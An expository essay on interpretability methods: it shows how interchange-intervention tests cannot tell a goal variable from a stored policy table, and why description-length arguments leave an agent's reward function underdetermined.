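# Goal variables that secretly encode the whole policy

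## Goals, planners and the interchange test

Interpretability researchers study what trained neural networks compute internally, and some of them look for goals. They hypothesize that in an agent, a system that chooses actions in some environment, one part of the network stores what the agent is trying to achieve and another part works out how to achieve it. If so, a researcher could read the goal from the network or replace it. But a network can behave as if it were built this way while storing something quite different.

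An agent on a five-by-five grid always walks directly to the north-east corner and stops there, wherever it starts. One way to build it is to store the target's coordinates, compare them with the agent's position, and step in a direction that reduces the distance. Another is to store a list of 25 moves, one for each square, with "stay put" for the corner. If the list is filled in correctly, both agents make the same move on every square, so nobody can tell them apart just by watching them walk.

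A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent can be in, so these two agents have the same policy. The list agent stores it as a policy table, which is a list with one entry for each situation. An explanation of the coordinate agent has two parts. The goal variable supposedly holds what the agent is trying to achieve (here, a pair of coordinates), and the planner turns a goal and a situation into an action. If $g$ is the goal, $s$ is the situation and $P$ is the planner, then the action is $P(g, s)$. Holding $g$ fixed while $s$ varies gives a policy, and changing $g$ gives a different policy from the same planner.

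Goal variables and planners are parts of a proposed explanation of a network. The network itself contains only weights and activations (the numbers its neurons take on during a run). The explanation is a high-level model, a small causal diagram of variables and mechanisms, where each mechanism computes one variable from others. For the walking agent, the variables are target, position and action, and the planner is the mechanism that computes the action from the target and position.

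The difference between the agents starts to matter when the grid or the goal changes. If the grid is enlarged to ten by ten, the coordinate agent's comparison still works on squares it has never visited, while the list has no entries for them. If a researcher wants the agent to walk to the south-west corner instead, she can change two numbers in the coordinate agent and leave the planner alone, but she has to rewrite all 25 entries in the list agent, because no move towards one corner is also a move towards the opposite one.

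Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, similarly treat prediction as the mark of a good explanation. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces match. If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the ability should carry over to pairs of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child failed on the arrows, the original test would have missed the ability it was meant to probe. They also point out that people almost never want to explain one fixed set of responses. People have seen a small sample of behaviour and want to know about the rest, including what the system will do after more training.

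### The interchange test

To check a high-level model, a researcher has to intervene on the network, which means setting some internal quantity to a chosen value and letting everything downstream run as usual. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when interventions on the high-level model and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model, $x$ for an input, $i$ for an intervention and $\tau$ for the translation from network to model, the condition is

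$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x)).$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the small model. The two results must match for every input and intervention that the translation covers.

Inserting arbitrary values into a variable is risky because the network may never normally produce them, and its response to them may reveal little about how it usually works. The usual solution is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable in one run to the value it took in another run and then lets the computation continue.

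*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the hierarchical equality task, a puzzle that psychologists use. The input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False if they match in only one. An obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables, "left pair matches" and "right pair matches", and a final mechanism that checks whether they have the same value. One test of the left-pair variable runs as follows.

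1. **Base run.** Give the network triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is False.
2. **Source run.** Give it square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Now only the right pair matches, and the answer is False again.
3. **Swap.** Repeat the base run, but overwrite the neurons that supposedly hold "left pair matches" with the values they had in the source run. Leave the neurons for the right pair as they were, and let the later layers finish the computation.
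4. **Compare.** In the high-level model the left-pair variable is now False and the right-pair variable is still False. They agree, so the model predicts True. The network passes this trial if its output is also True.

The example is well chosen because neither run outputs True by itself, so a swap that only carried over the source run's output would produce False and fail.

With three shapes and four positions there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of one variable. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to agree with the high-level model on all of these combinations, and checked the agreement in code. Trained networks rarely agree on all of them, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interchange interventions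 after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure is just ordinary accuracy on the task.

The same procedure applies to the walking agent if its target varies from run to run, since a single fixed target would leave nothing to swap. In the base run, the agent stands in the centre and the target is in the north-east corner. In the source run, the target is in the south-west corner. The researcher copies the supposed goal variable from the source run into the base run, and the high-level model predicts that the agent will now step south or west. If the prediction holds across many pairs of runs, she has the standard evidence for a goal variable, although a stored policy table can pass the same test.

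### Finding the variable inside a network

The researcher knows which neurons to overwrite in a hand-built network, but in a trained one a single quantity is usually spread over many neurons and each neuron contributes to several quantities. She therefore needs an alignment map, an invertible function that translates the network's activations into the variables of the high-level model. Each variable is represented by some coordinates of the translated activations, and any remaining coordinates represent nothing in the model. The function must be invertible so that, after swapping a variable, she can convert the result back into activations and let the network continue.

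*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the need for such a map with a network of only two hidden neurons. The network computes logical AND, so it should output True only when both inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, and the output step adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8 and gives True if the result is positive. On the input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and the result is −1.2, so the output is False. On (1, 1), they hold 0.60 and 1.28. The interchange test here uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swaps the first input. The high-level model then gives True, because both inputs are now 1. In the network, copying the first neuron from source to base gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is False, so the test fails.

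The choice of coordinates caused the failure. If the researcher first undoes the 20-degree rotation, one coordinate is exactly the first input. After she swaps that coordinate and rotates back, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. The output is then 0.08, which corresponds to True, as the model predicts.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each high-level variable gets. She then runs interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates and measures how far the network's outputs are from the high-level model's predictions. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation to shrink that gap, while the network and the high-level model stay frozen.

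On a network trained to solve the equality task, the search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to fit the rotation, so they tend to overstate the accuracy. Still, the method did not give high accuracy to every model that solves the task. A high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first shape also solves it perfectly, since it can leave all the comparing to the final step, but its interchange intervention accuracy never rose above 0.55, where chance is 0.50. How flexible the map should be is a separate problem, since a very flexible one can create agreement that depends little on the network.

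Their other experiment is more worrying for anyone looking for goals. They further trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. The high-level model had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and the search again found a perfect alignment. Geiger and colleagues then learned another rotation within the coordinates they had found. This split the supposed entailment variable almost completely into a record of one word and a record of the other, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98. The network had stored the two words needed for the judgement, and the perfect score had not revealed this. In the equality network, the same attempt did no better than chance, so the variable there does seem to hold the relation itself. A variable labelled "target" could likewise contain much more than a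 target.

### Measuring size in bits

One way to notice surplus contents is to measure their description length, the number of bits needed to write them down in a stated code. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 bits each. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly nothing much shorter than the sequence itself will reproduce it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and its description length is roughly 7,200 bits by the standard entropy formula. Regularity makes a description short, and a list of moves that all lead to the same square is very regular.

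Coordinates take fewer bits than a table of moves, but they are useless without a planner, so the length of an explanation of behaviour has to include the planner's bits too. The usual way to measure this total is the two-part code, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes as a message from a sender to a receiver. The sender first transmits the hypothesis $H$ and then the data $D$ encoded with its help, choosing the hypothesis that minimises the total length, $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$. For the walking agent, $H$ would be a planner with a goal and $D$ the observed moves. A crude planner shortens the first part but lengthens the second, where the sender has to correct every move the planner gets wrong. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so a careless choice of code makes the result arbitrary.

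Kolmogorov complexity removes much of that freedom. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a fixed programming language, so any regularity that a computer can exploit can lower it. Changing the language changes the complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains why. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for an object gives a LISP program for the same object, longer by the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can decide the comparison for small ones, such as the coordinates of a target.

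There is also no general way to compute the number. The obvious method is to run every program up to a certain length and keep the shortest one that prints the object. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains that this runs into the halting problem, because some programs never stop and no procedure can identify all of them. A researcher can run the candidates for longer and longer, and her estimate will never rise, but she can't in general tell whether it is close to the true value. In practice, people approximate the number by compressing the object with an ordinary program such as gzip and measuring the size of the output. Finding a short description shows that an object is simple, relative to the chosen language, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the object is complex.

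## How a stored policy passes the interchange test

A researcher cannot use the interchange test to find out what a supposed goal contains, because of an algebraic fact that holds for every function of two inputs. She should understand this before she measures how long the goal is.

Let $f(c, s)$ be the action an agent takes. The context $c$ is whatever in the input sets the agent's task, such as a signal that marks the target. The situation $s$ is, for the walking agent, its position. Fixing $c$ leaves a policy, whose policy table is $T_c$. So

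$$f(c, s) = T_c(s).$$

On the right-hand side, the context selects a table, and the agent then reads the entry for its situation. Logicians and programmers call this rewriting currying. It is valid however the agent computes $f$, whether by comparing coordinates or by looking up moves.

Two high-level models now compete to explain the same network. In the goal-and-planner model, the context fixes a goal $g(c)$ and the planner computes the action $P(g(c), s)$. In the table model, the context fixes a table whose entry for each situation is the move the planner would have chosen, so $T_c(s) = P(g(c), s)$. Take a base run with context $c$ and situation $s$, and a source run with context $c'$ and situation $s'$. Swapping the goal from source to base gives

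$$P(g(c'), s).$$

Swapping the table gives $T_{c'}(s)$, which is $P(g(c'), s)$ by definition, so the two models' predictions match for every choice of base and source. They also match if the researcher swaps the situation instead, since both models then give $P(g(c), s')$. This follows from the definitions rather than from experiments, so no set of interchanges can provide evidence for one model over the other.

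Knowing which neurons are involved doesn't distinguish a goal from a table of moves either. Suppose a map translates a group of neurons into the goal. If the researcher adds a step from each goal to its table, the map translates the same neurons into a table. The reverse step works whenever different goals have different tables. But if two goals lead to the same moves everywhere, a network that stores tables will have a single internal state for both. Geiger and colleagues note that causal abstraction fails under an alignment in which one internal state must be read in two ways. Interchange intervention accuracy could still be perfect, because it compares only final outputs.

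An explanation whose "goal" is a policy table and whose "planner" only reads the table is a relabelled policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) construct one that uses a reward function as the goal. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. For any policy $\pi$, they define $R_\pi(s, a)$ to be 1 if $a$ is the action $\pi$ takes in situation $s$, and 0 otherwise. They pair it with a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so the pair reproduces $\pi$ exactly.

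The argument concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, but it also applies to interchanges. If every context has its own reward function of this kind, swapping the reward function has the same effect as swapping the table. A researcher who found such a variable could truthfully call it a reward function, even though it would contain only the agent's moves.

### An eight-by-eight grid

Suppose the walking agent now lives on a grid of 64 squares, any of which can be the target. Each square has a column and a row, counted from the south-west corner, so (2, 7) is in the second column and the seventh row. At each step, the agent must try to move north, south, east or west. Its planner moves it east or west until it is in the target's column, then north if the target is further north, and otherwise south. An agent on the target therefore steps south and comes back, or pushes against the edge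 if it is in the bottom row.

In the base run, the agent is at (2, 3) and the target is at (7, 3), so it steps east. In the source run, the agent is at (5, 5) and the target is at (2, 7), so it steps west. The researcher copies the supposed goal variable from the source run into the base run. Under the goal-and-planner model, the agent is still at (2, 3) but its target is now (2, 7), directly north. The model therefore predicts a step north, which neither run produced.

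Under the table model, she has copied the table for target (2, 7). It has "east" for every square in column 1 and "west" for every square in columns 3 to 8. In column 2 it has "north" for rows 1 to 6 and "south" for rows 7 and 8. The entry for (2, 3) is "north", so this model makes the same prediction.

With 64 targets and 64 positions, there are 4,096 possible inputs and 16,777,216 pairs of base and source. The two models agree on every pair because each swap combines the target from the source run with the position from the base run, and that combination is one of the 4,096 ordinary inputs. Both models predict the move the agent makes on that input, so every prediction in the test was already in the record of the agent's ordinary behaviour.

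The test still shows the researcher where the network holds whatever depends on the target, but not whether that is a pair of coordinates or 64 moves. A wrong choice of neurons will usually fail. If the network passes, the neurons she chose carry the target's influence on the move, and copying them doesn't also copy the source run's position.

### Why counting values does not expose the table

A table seems much bigger than a target, which suggests counting how many values the variable can take as a check. With four possible moves on each of 64 squares, there are $4^{64}$ possible tables, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, but only 64 possible targets.

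But the network never produces most of those tables. The context selects the table through one of only 64 targets, so only 64 tables ever occur, all different under the rule above. A variable with 64 values carries at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits of information about the input, whether the values are targets or tables. If a researcher records the neurons over every possible run, she finds 64 distinct states in both cases. The number of neurons doesn't help much to tell the cases apart, because a network can spread two coordinates over hundreds of neurons.

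The formal definitions confine the test to these 64 values. Geiger and colleagues define the translation of an intermediate variable only for values that some real input produces. Abstraction tested by interchanges covers only states that arise from the low-level system itself, so *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats it as a weaker relation than full abstraction.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines a stricter standard, a strong form of abstraction in which every intervention on the high-level model must be allowed and must have a counterpart in the low-level model. On the grid, the table variable would then have to accept all $4^{64}$ tables, including the one with "north" on every square. A network that holds only two coordinates has no state for that table, so the table model would fail as an explanation of the network. However, a defender of the table model can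 avoid this failure by declaring that the variable has only 64 possible values. Such a restriction is legitimate. The same paper gives an example about the energy of an object where the strong relation fails, and it obtains a sensible weaker abstraction by disallowing one kind of intervention.

### Three networks with the same score

At least three different networks would score perfectly on the grid. They are hypothetical designs, chosen to show what the score leaves open.

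If the network has a goal with a planner after it, the neurons hold the target's column and row. Later layers compare them with the agent's position and choose a move.

In a **compiled policy**, early layers use the target to work out the right move for each of the 64 squares, and the neurons the researcher swaps hold the resulting table. Later layers only read the entry for the agent's square. This network does have a goal and a planner, but they come before the variable the researcher is examining.

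The network has no planner. Its weights contain 64 ready-made tables, with 4,096 moves in total. The target signal selects one table and copies it into the neurons, where later layers read it. No part of the network compares the target with a position.

The differences matter when the researcher wants to predict behavior in new situations. Suppose training never used (4, 6) as a target. The first two networks can still handle it if their comparisons work for any pair of coordinates, but the third has no table for it. On a larger grid, the compiled policy contains a planner but, like the list agent, has no entries for the new squares. The researcher can still give the compiled policy a new target by changing two numbers, if she finds the earlier layer that holds the target.

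Several explanations can also score perfectly on the same trained network, at least when the network is very small. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wrote two candidate algorithms with different intermediate steps and searched for groups of neurons that could correspond to those steps. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

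The median number of perfect fits rose from 8 to 3,700 as the networks' hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, and fewer than 2% of networks across these sizes had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for agents with many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues warn that they studied toy networks and that large language models may behave differently.

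One reply is that several explanations do no harm if each one predicts behaviour and lets people control the network. That is reasonable for the 64 familiar targets on the grid, where the goal and the table both predict every move correctly. It doesn't work for the target left out of training, where the right prediction depends on which network the researcher has. The goal and the table are also more alike than the XOR algorithms, which use different intermediate steps. They are two readings of the same neurons, so more swaps won't distinguish them.

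### Changing part of the variable

An interchange replaces the whole variable at once. A researcher can learn more by changing one part of it, then placing the agent on each square in turn to see whether its move changes in one situation or in many. This partial-edit test is inferred from the grid example and is not an established method. The numbers below follow from the planner's rule, with a starting target of (2, 7).

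| Edit | Squares where the move changes |
|---|---|
| Target's column from 2 to 7 | 48 |
| Target's column from 2 to 3 | 16 |
| Target's row from 7 to 3 | 4 |
| Target's row from 7 to 6 | 1 |
| One entry of a policy table | 1 |

Changing the target's column from 2 to 7 changes the agent's move on three quarters of the squares, and all the new moves fit a single new target. Changing one table entry changes the move on only one of the 64 squares. If every part of the variable that the researcher can find controls only one square, she has good evidence that the variable stores a table.

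The fourth row of the table shows that a single edit isn't enough. Moving a real target one square south changes the agent's move only at (2, 6), exactly as a table edit would. Some goals are also local. If an agent only wants to avoid one square, removing that goal leaves its behavior the same almost everywhere. So she has to try many edits and look at the whole pattern.

A table can also look like a goal. In each of the 64 tables, all the squares in a column have the same move unless the target is in that column. A network could save space by storing that shared move once, and then one edit would change the move for all eight squares. If it exploits every such regularity, it can end up storing just a column and a row, with later layers working out the moves. The compressed table is then the target, and the layers that unpack it are a planner. There is no sharp line between a compressed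 table and a target with a planner, which is one reason to ask about description length.

Editing a table entry also risks inserting a value that the network never produces, since a table with one altered entry usually doesn't match any target. Editing coordinates is safer because combining the column from one run with the row from another always gives one of the 64 familiar targets.

The parts can also be hard to find. A network might mark each target with its own neuron, leaving no row or column to edit. Even when parts exist, they may appear only in the right coordinates. Geiger and colleagues, for example, needed a second rotation to split BERT's supposed entailment variable into representations of two words.

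Finally, the interchange test can't distinguish a compiled policy from a table with no planner, because both have a table where the researcher makes her edits. To distinguish them, she would have to look at earlier layers or try a target that wasn't used in training.

### Splitting the planner

The interchange test checks what goes into and comes out of each mechanism in the high-level model, but not how the mechanism works. The blog post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* shows this with a related test. Causal scrubbing replaces values inside a network with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether performance drops. In the post's example, a program takes two digits from 1 to 9 and computes whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$, while the hypothesis is that it computes whether $x_0 > x_1$. The two comparisons always give the same answer, and the test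 found no loss after 10,000 resamplings, even though the hypothesis leaves out the reciprocals.

A comment on the post points to a remedy. If a hypothesis describes a sorting program as quicksort and breaks it into its separate steps, the test will reject it when the program uses merge sort. The high-level model of the grid planner can likewise have two intermediate variables instead of a single step that maps target and position to a move. One variable records whether the target's column is to the east, to the west or the same, and the other records whether the target is further north.

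In an example base run, the agent is at (2, 3) and the target is at (7, 7). The target is to the east and further north, so the agent steps east. In the source run, the agent is at (5, 5) and the target is at (5, 2). The column is the same and the target isn't further north, so the agent steps south. The researcher then replaces only the base run's column variable with the source run's. The model predicts north, because the column is now the same and the base run's target is still further north.

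A network that reads a table will fail this trial if she looks in a layer that holds only the table and the agent's position. She can copy any table entries from the source run, along with the agent's column or row, but the result is always "east" or "south" because the tables for (7, 7) and (5, 2) contain no other moves at the squares she can reach. The layer doesn't record that the target was further north, since the table for (7, 7) has only "east" at those squares.

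However, a network with no planner can pass the test if she copies both the target's column and the agent's column at the input. The target is then at (5, 7) and the agent at (5, 3), so any network that walks correctly will step north. The supposed column variable would be a pair of raw inputs, much like the pair of words in BERT. She therefore has to show that some later layer holds the result of the comparison, separately from the two columns.

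Splitting the planner into smaller steps also leaves the original problem in each step. Each step is still a function of two inputs, so it could itself be a table. A table for comparing two columns needs only 64 stored answers, one for each pair. Few people would object to a table that small inside a planner, but the interchange test sets no limit on table size.

A policy can also be stored in the planner. A network's goal variable can hold the target's actual coordinates while its later layers store all 4,096 moves, one for each combination of target and position. This network passes both the interchange test and the partial-edit test, because changing the column makes the later layers look up moves for a different target. In the extreme case, the planner follows one fixed policy whatever the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such planners, but on the grid a swap would immediately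 reveal one, since the agent's moves would never change with the target.

The third place where a policy can be hidden is the alignment map, which translates between activations and variables. If the map is flexible enough, it can determine the moves itself, and the researcher may then credit the network with a policy that she supplied.

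## Why the shortest description of one policy does not reveal its goal

The interchange test sets no limit on how long a goal may be, so an obvious remedy is to prefer the shortest explanation that passes. A target on the eight-by-eight grid takes 6 bits, while a table of 64 moves takes 128 bits, at 2 bits per move. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this difference is not enough to rule out the table when there is only one policy to explain.

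They study inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of having a machine infer what people want from what they do. A person has a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes the reward function and returns a complete policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For the walking agent, $p(g)$ is the policy that assigns the move $P(g, s)$ to each square $s$. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy if it produces exactly that policy.

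Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment responds to each action, so watching longer would add nothing. Even so, every reward function is compatible with any policy $\pi$, because some planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. An observer who acts on a guessed reward function can therefore go badly wrong. Whatever the observer does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

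Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even an observer who knows the planner can recover the reward function only up to a potential, a number attached to each state. Adding the discounted potential of each state the agent enters to its reward, and subtracting the potential of the state it leaves, doesn't change its best choices. Observing the agent in more environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the rewards up to a constant. But more environments don't help an observer who also has to infer the planner, since a planner that ignores its reward can reproduce the behaviour in all of them.

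### Three pairs that fit any policy

Suppose the target on the grid is (7, 3) in every run. The intended explanation is that the agent wants to reach that square and moves first to its column, then towards its row. Armstrong and Mindermann define three other planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate and which fit any policy.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 for a move that ends on (7, 3), otherwise 0 | Goes to the target's column, then towards its row |
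| Indifferent | 0 for every move | Follows the agent's policy, whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for the move the agent makes on each square, 0 for the others | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the move the agent makes on each square, 0 for the others | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |

The greedy pair is the relabelled policy, with the whole policy stored in the goal. The indifferent pair stores the policy in the planner and leaves the goal empty. The anti-greedy pair reverses both signs in the greedy pair, so it describes an agent that dislikes every move it makes and always chooses the worst one available.

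### Why the degenerate pairs are short

The greedy pair has a short description even though its reward function has 256 entries, one for each of four moves on 64 squares. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and that program doesn't have to list the entries. It can use the column-then-row rule and the coordinates (7, 3) to work out the agent's move on any square, and assign that move a reward of 1. The program for the intended pair contains the same rule and coordinates, so the greedy pair's program is only a few instructions longer.

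The general proof converts any compatible pair $(p, R)$ into the degenerate ones.

1. Apply $p$ to $R$. The result is $\pi$, because the pair is compatible.
2. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that returns $\pi$ for any input, and add a reward function that is always 0.
3. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that runs $\pi$ on the situation and returns 1 if the action matches, and add the greedy planner.
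4. For the anti-greedy pair, reverse both signs in the greedy pair.

The conversions use a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or finding the action with the highest reward. In most programming languages, finding that action takes a loop and a comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if these conversions, and a reversal of both signs in any pair, never lengthen the shortest description by more than $c$ bits. If $K_L$ is Kolmogorov complexity in the language $L$, $p_g$ the greedy planner and $R_\pi$ its reward function, then

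$$K_L(p_g, R_\pi) \le K_L(p, R) + c$$

for every compatible pair, including the shortest one. The same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs. This is their Proposition 7, which places all three within $c$ bits of the shortest compatible pair.

This proof depends mostly on the definition of a $c$-reasonable language. Ordinary languages plausibly satisfy that definition for a small $c$, but this is an informal judgement, and Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure for $c$.

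A gap of a few bits can still matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit. A pair that is 10 bits shorter than another starts out about 1,000 times more probable. Proposition 7 limits how much shorter any pair can be than the relabelled policy, but it doesn't show that the relabelled policy is the shortest.

### A goal and its opposite

Proposition 8 concerns a different kind of mistake. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. It treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward. If it receives the negated reward function, the two reversals cancel:

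$$-p(-R) = p(R).$$

So $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy as $(p, R)$. Reversing both signs again restores the original pair, so neither description can be more than $c$ bits longer than the other.

On the grid, the negated version of the intended pair describes an agent that wants to avoid (7, 3) but always acts as if it wanted to go there. A researcher who only wants to predict the agent's moves can use either description. The choice matters if she wants to build a better planner for the same goal, because one reward function would make the new agent go to (7, 3) and the other would make it stay away.

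A suitable programming language can make such a tie in complexity exact. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) study environments that give an agent rewards and punishments. They modify a universal programming language so that every program begins with one of two keywords, one of which reverses the signs of all the rewards. Every environment then has the same complexity as the version with reversed rewards. The same method would work for planner-reward pairs and would add one bit to each program.

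### What remains a conjecture

Neither proposition shows that the intended explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer for humans (Conjecture 9), and they describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative.

They argue first that human biases are very detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of someone's planner has to specify how strong such effects are in every situation. The greedy pair doesn't need this detail, because it treats whatever the person does as exactly what they wanted.

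Judgements about rationality also depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Dividing a policy into preferences and biases therefore involves choices that the policy alone doesn't determine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to make this division.

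The blog post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so an observer who knows only the behaviour needs some further assumption. One commenter doubted the premise, since human behaviour also contains a lot of information unrelated to preferences.

### Could the intended pair still be the shortest?

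A critic replied in an online discussion that Occam's razor may be enough. The intended pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, because the policy is complicated too. The program for the greedy pair might then contain the intended planner and reward function, as it does on the grid. A search through programs in order of length would find the intended pair first. Proposition 7 doesn't exclude this. Neither do the arguments from the complexity of human biases, since they don't compare the intended pair with the shortest program for the same behaviour.

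The disagreement is about how much extra information the division needs once the policy is known. An intended pair determines both the policy and a record of where the person falls short of their goals. If a short program can compute that record from the policy, the pair's shortest description is only a little longer than the policy's. Otherwise, it must be longer by roughly the length of the missing information. The walking agent takes a shortest route to (7, 3) from every other square, so there is almost no bias to record and the intended pair is short. Conjecture 9 may be true of people but not of simple artificial agents.

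The critic also objected that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. They could use empty initial conditions and a single law stating that exactly these events happen, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both versions are only slightly longer than the shortest program for the same history.

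A physicist who only wants to predict events can accept any of these versions, since they all give the same history. They differ on what would have happened under other conditions. If the law merely lists events, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the law would imply that publishing nuclear launch codes has no consequences. The comparison with physics is useful to a researcher who wants to change an agent's goal, because she also needs to know what would happen under other conditions. But she has far less evidence if she observes only a single policy, because physicists see the same laws operate on many successive states of the world, while she sees the planner operate on only one reward function and must infer what it would do with another.

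Another way to choose a pair is to add an assumption. A comment on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* suggests assuming that human values are simple and that people are fairly good at achieving them. Assuming competence excludes the anti-greedy pair and the negated version of the intended pair. It doesn't exclude the greedy pair, in which the agent is perfectly competent, so the assumption that values are simple has to exclude that one. Armstrong and Mindermann wouldn't object to such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions. They claim that the observer has to add them because behaviour and simplicity alone don't supply them.

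An observer who asks people what they want still has to make an assumption. Speaking is an action, so when someone says "if I were more rational, I would be exercising," the greedy pair can assign a reward of 1 to saying those words. To use the statement to separate the person's goal from their failure to pursue it, the observer has to assume that it is at least partly a report about preferences. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that people choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the agent.

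### Counting computation time

Program length doesn't measure how slowly a program runs. The greedy planner checks the reward for every action, and each check runs the policy, so on the grid it runs the policy four times per move. Appendix A of the paper discusses measures that include running time. One takes a program for the planner and a program for the reward function, and adds the logarithm of their joint running time to their combined length. The pair's complexity is the smallest total that any two such programs achieve. Because this measure uses the logarithm of the running time, running the policy four times instead of once adds only about 2 bits. Another measure adds the running time itself, so the repetition increases the total much more.

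Neither measure eliminates the indifferent pair, whose planner ignores the reward and takes about as long as the policy does. To show the same for the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the planner receives the reward function's code and can inspect it. A modified greedy planner checks whether the code has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches". If it does, the planner extracts the policy, runs it once and returns the action. This planner gives the same answers as the ordinary greedy planner and takes only slightly longer than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

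Limiting the length of only one part doesn't help, since the reward function is trivial in the indifferent pair and the planner is trivial in the greedy pair. A rule requiring both parts to have similar lengths would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest. On the grid, for example, the planner could contain the moves for the western half and the reward function the moves for the eastern half.

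### Does the choice of language matter?

Description length depends on the language used, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result is false in some languages. For example, a language could describe the intended pair with the single symbol 0 and require extremely long descriptions for every other pair.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an extreme example of this freedom. He takes an ordinary universal computer and a string of a million random bits, which almost certainly has no short program. He defines a second computer that prints the string when its input is 0. If the input begins with 1, it runs the rest of the input as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is also universal, yet the string's complexity is one bit on it and about a million bits on the first. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes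 the opposite distortion, a machine on which a string of zeros is more complex than any other string of its length.

A defender of the intended pair could therefore choose a language that favours it, but giving the pair a short name isn't enough. In an ordinary programming language, other programs can call a named function. A program for the greedy pair could call the intended planner, compare its move with the one under consideration and return 1 or 0, so the greedy pair's description would get shorter too. To escape Proposition 7, the language must also make it hard for programs to reuse the pair or to perform one of the basic operations. Such a language would favour the intended explanation only because its designer had already chosen that explanation.

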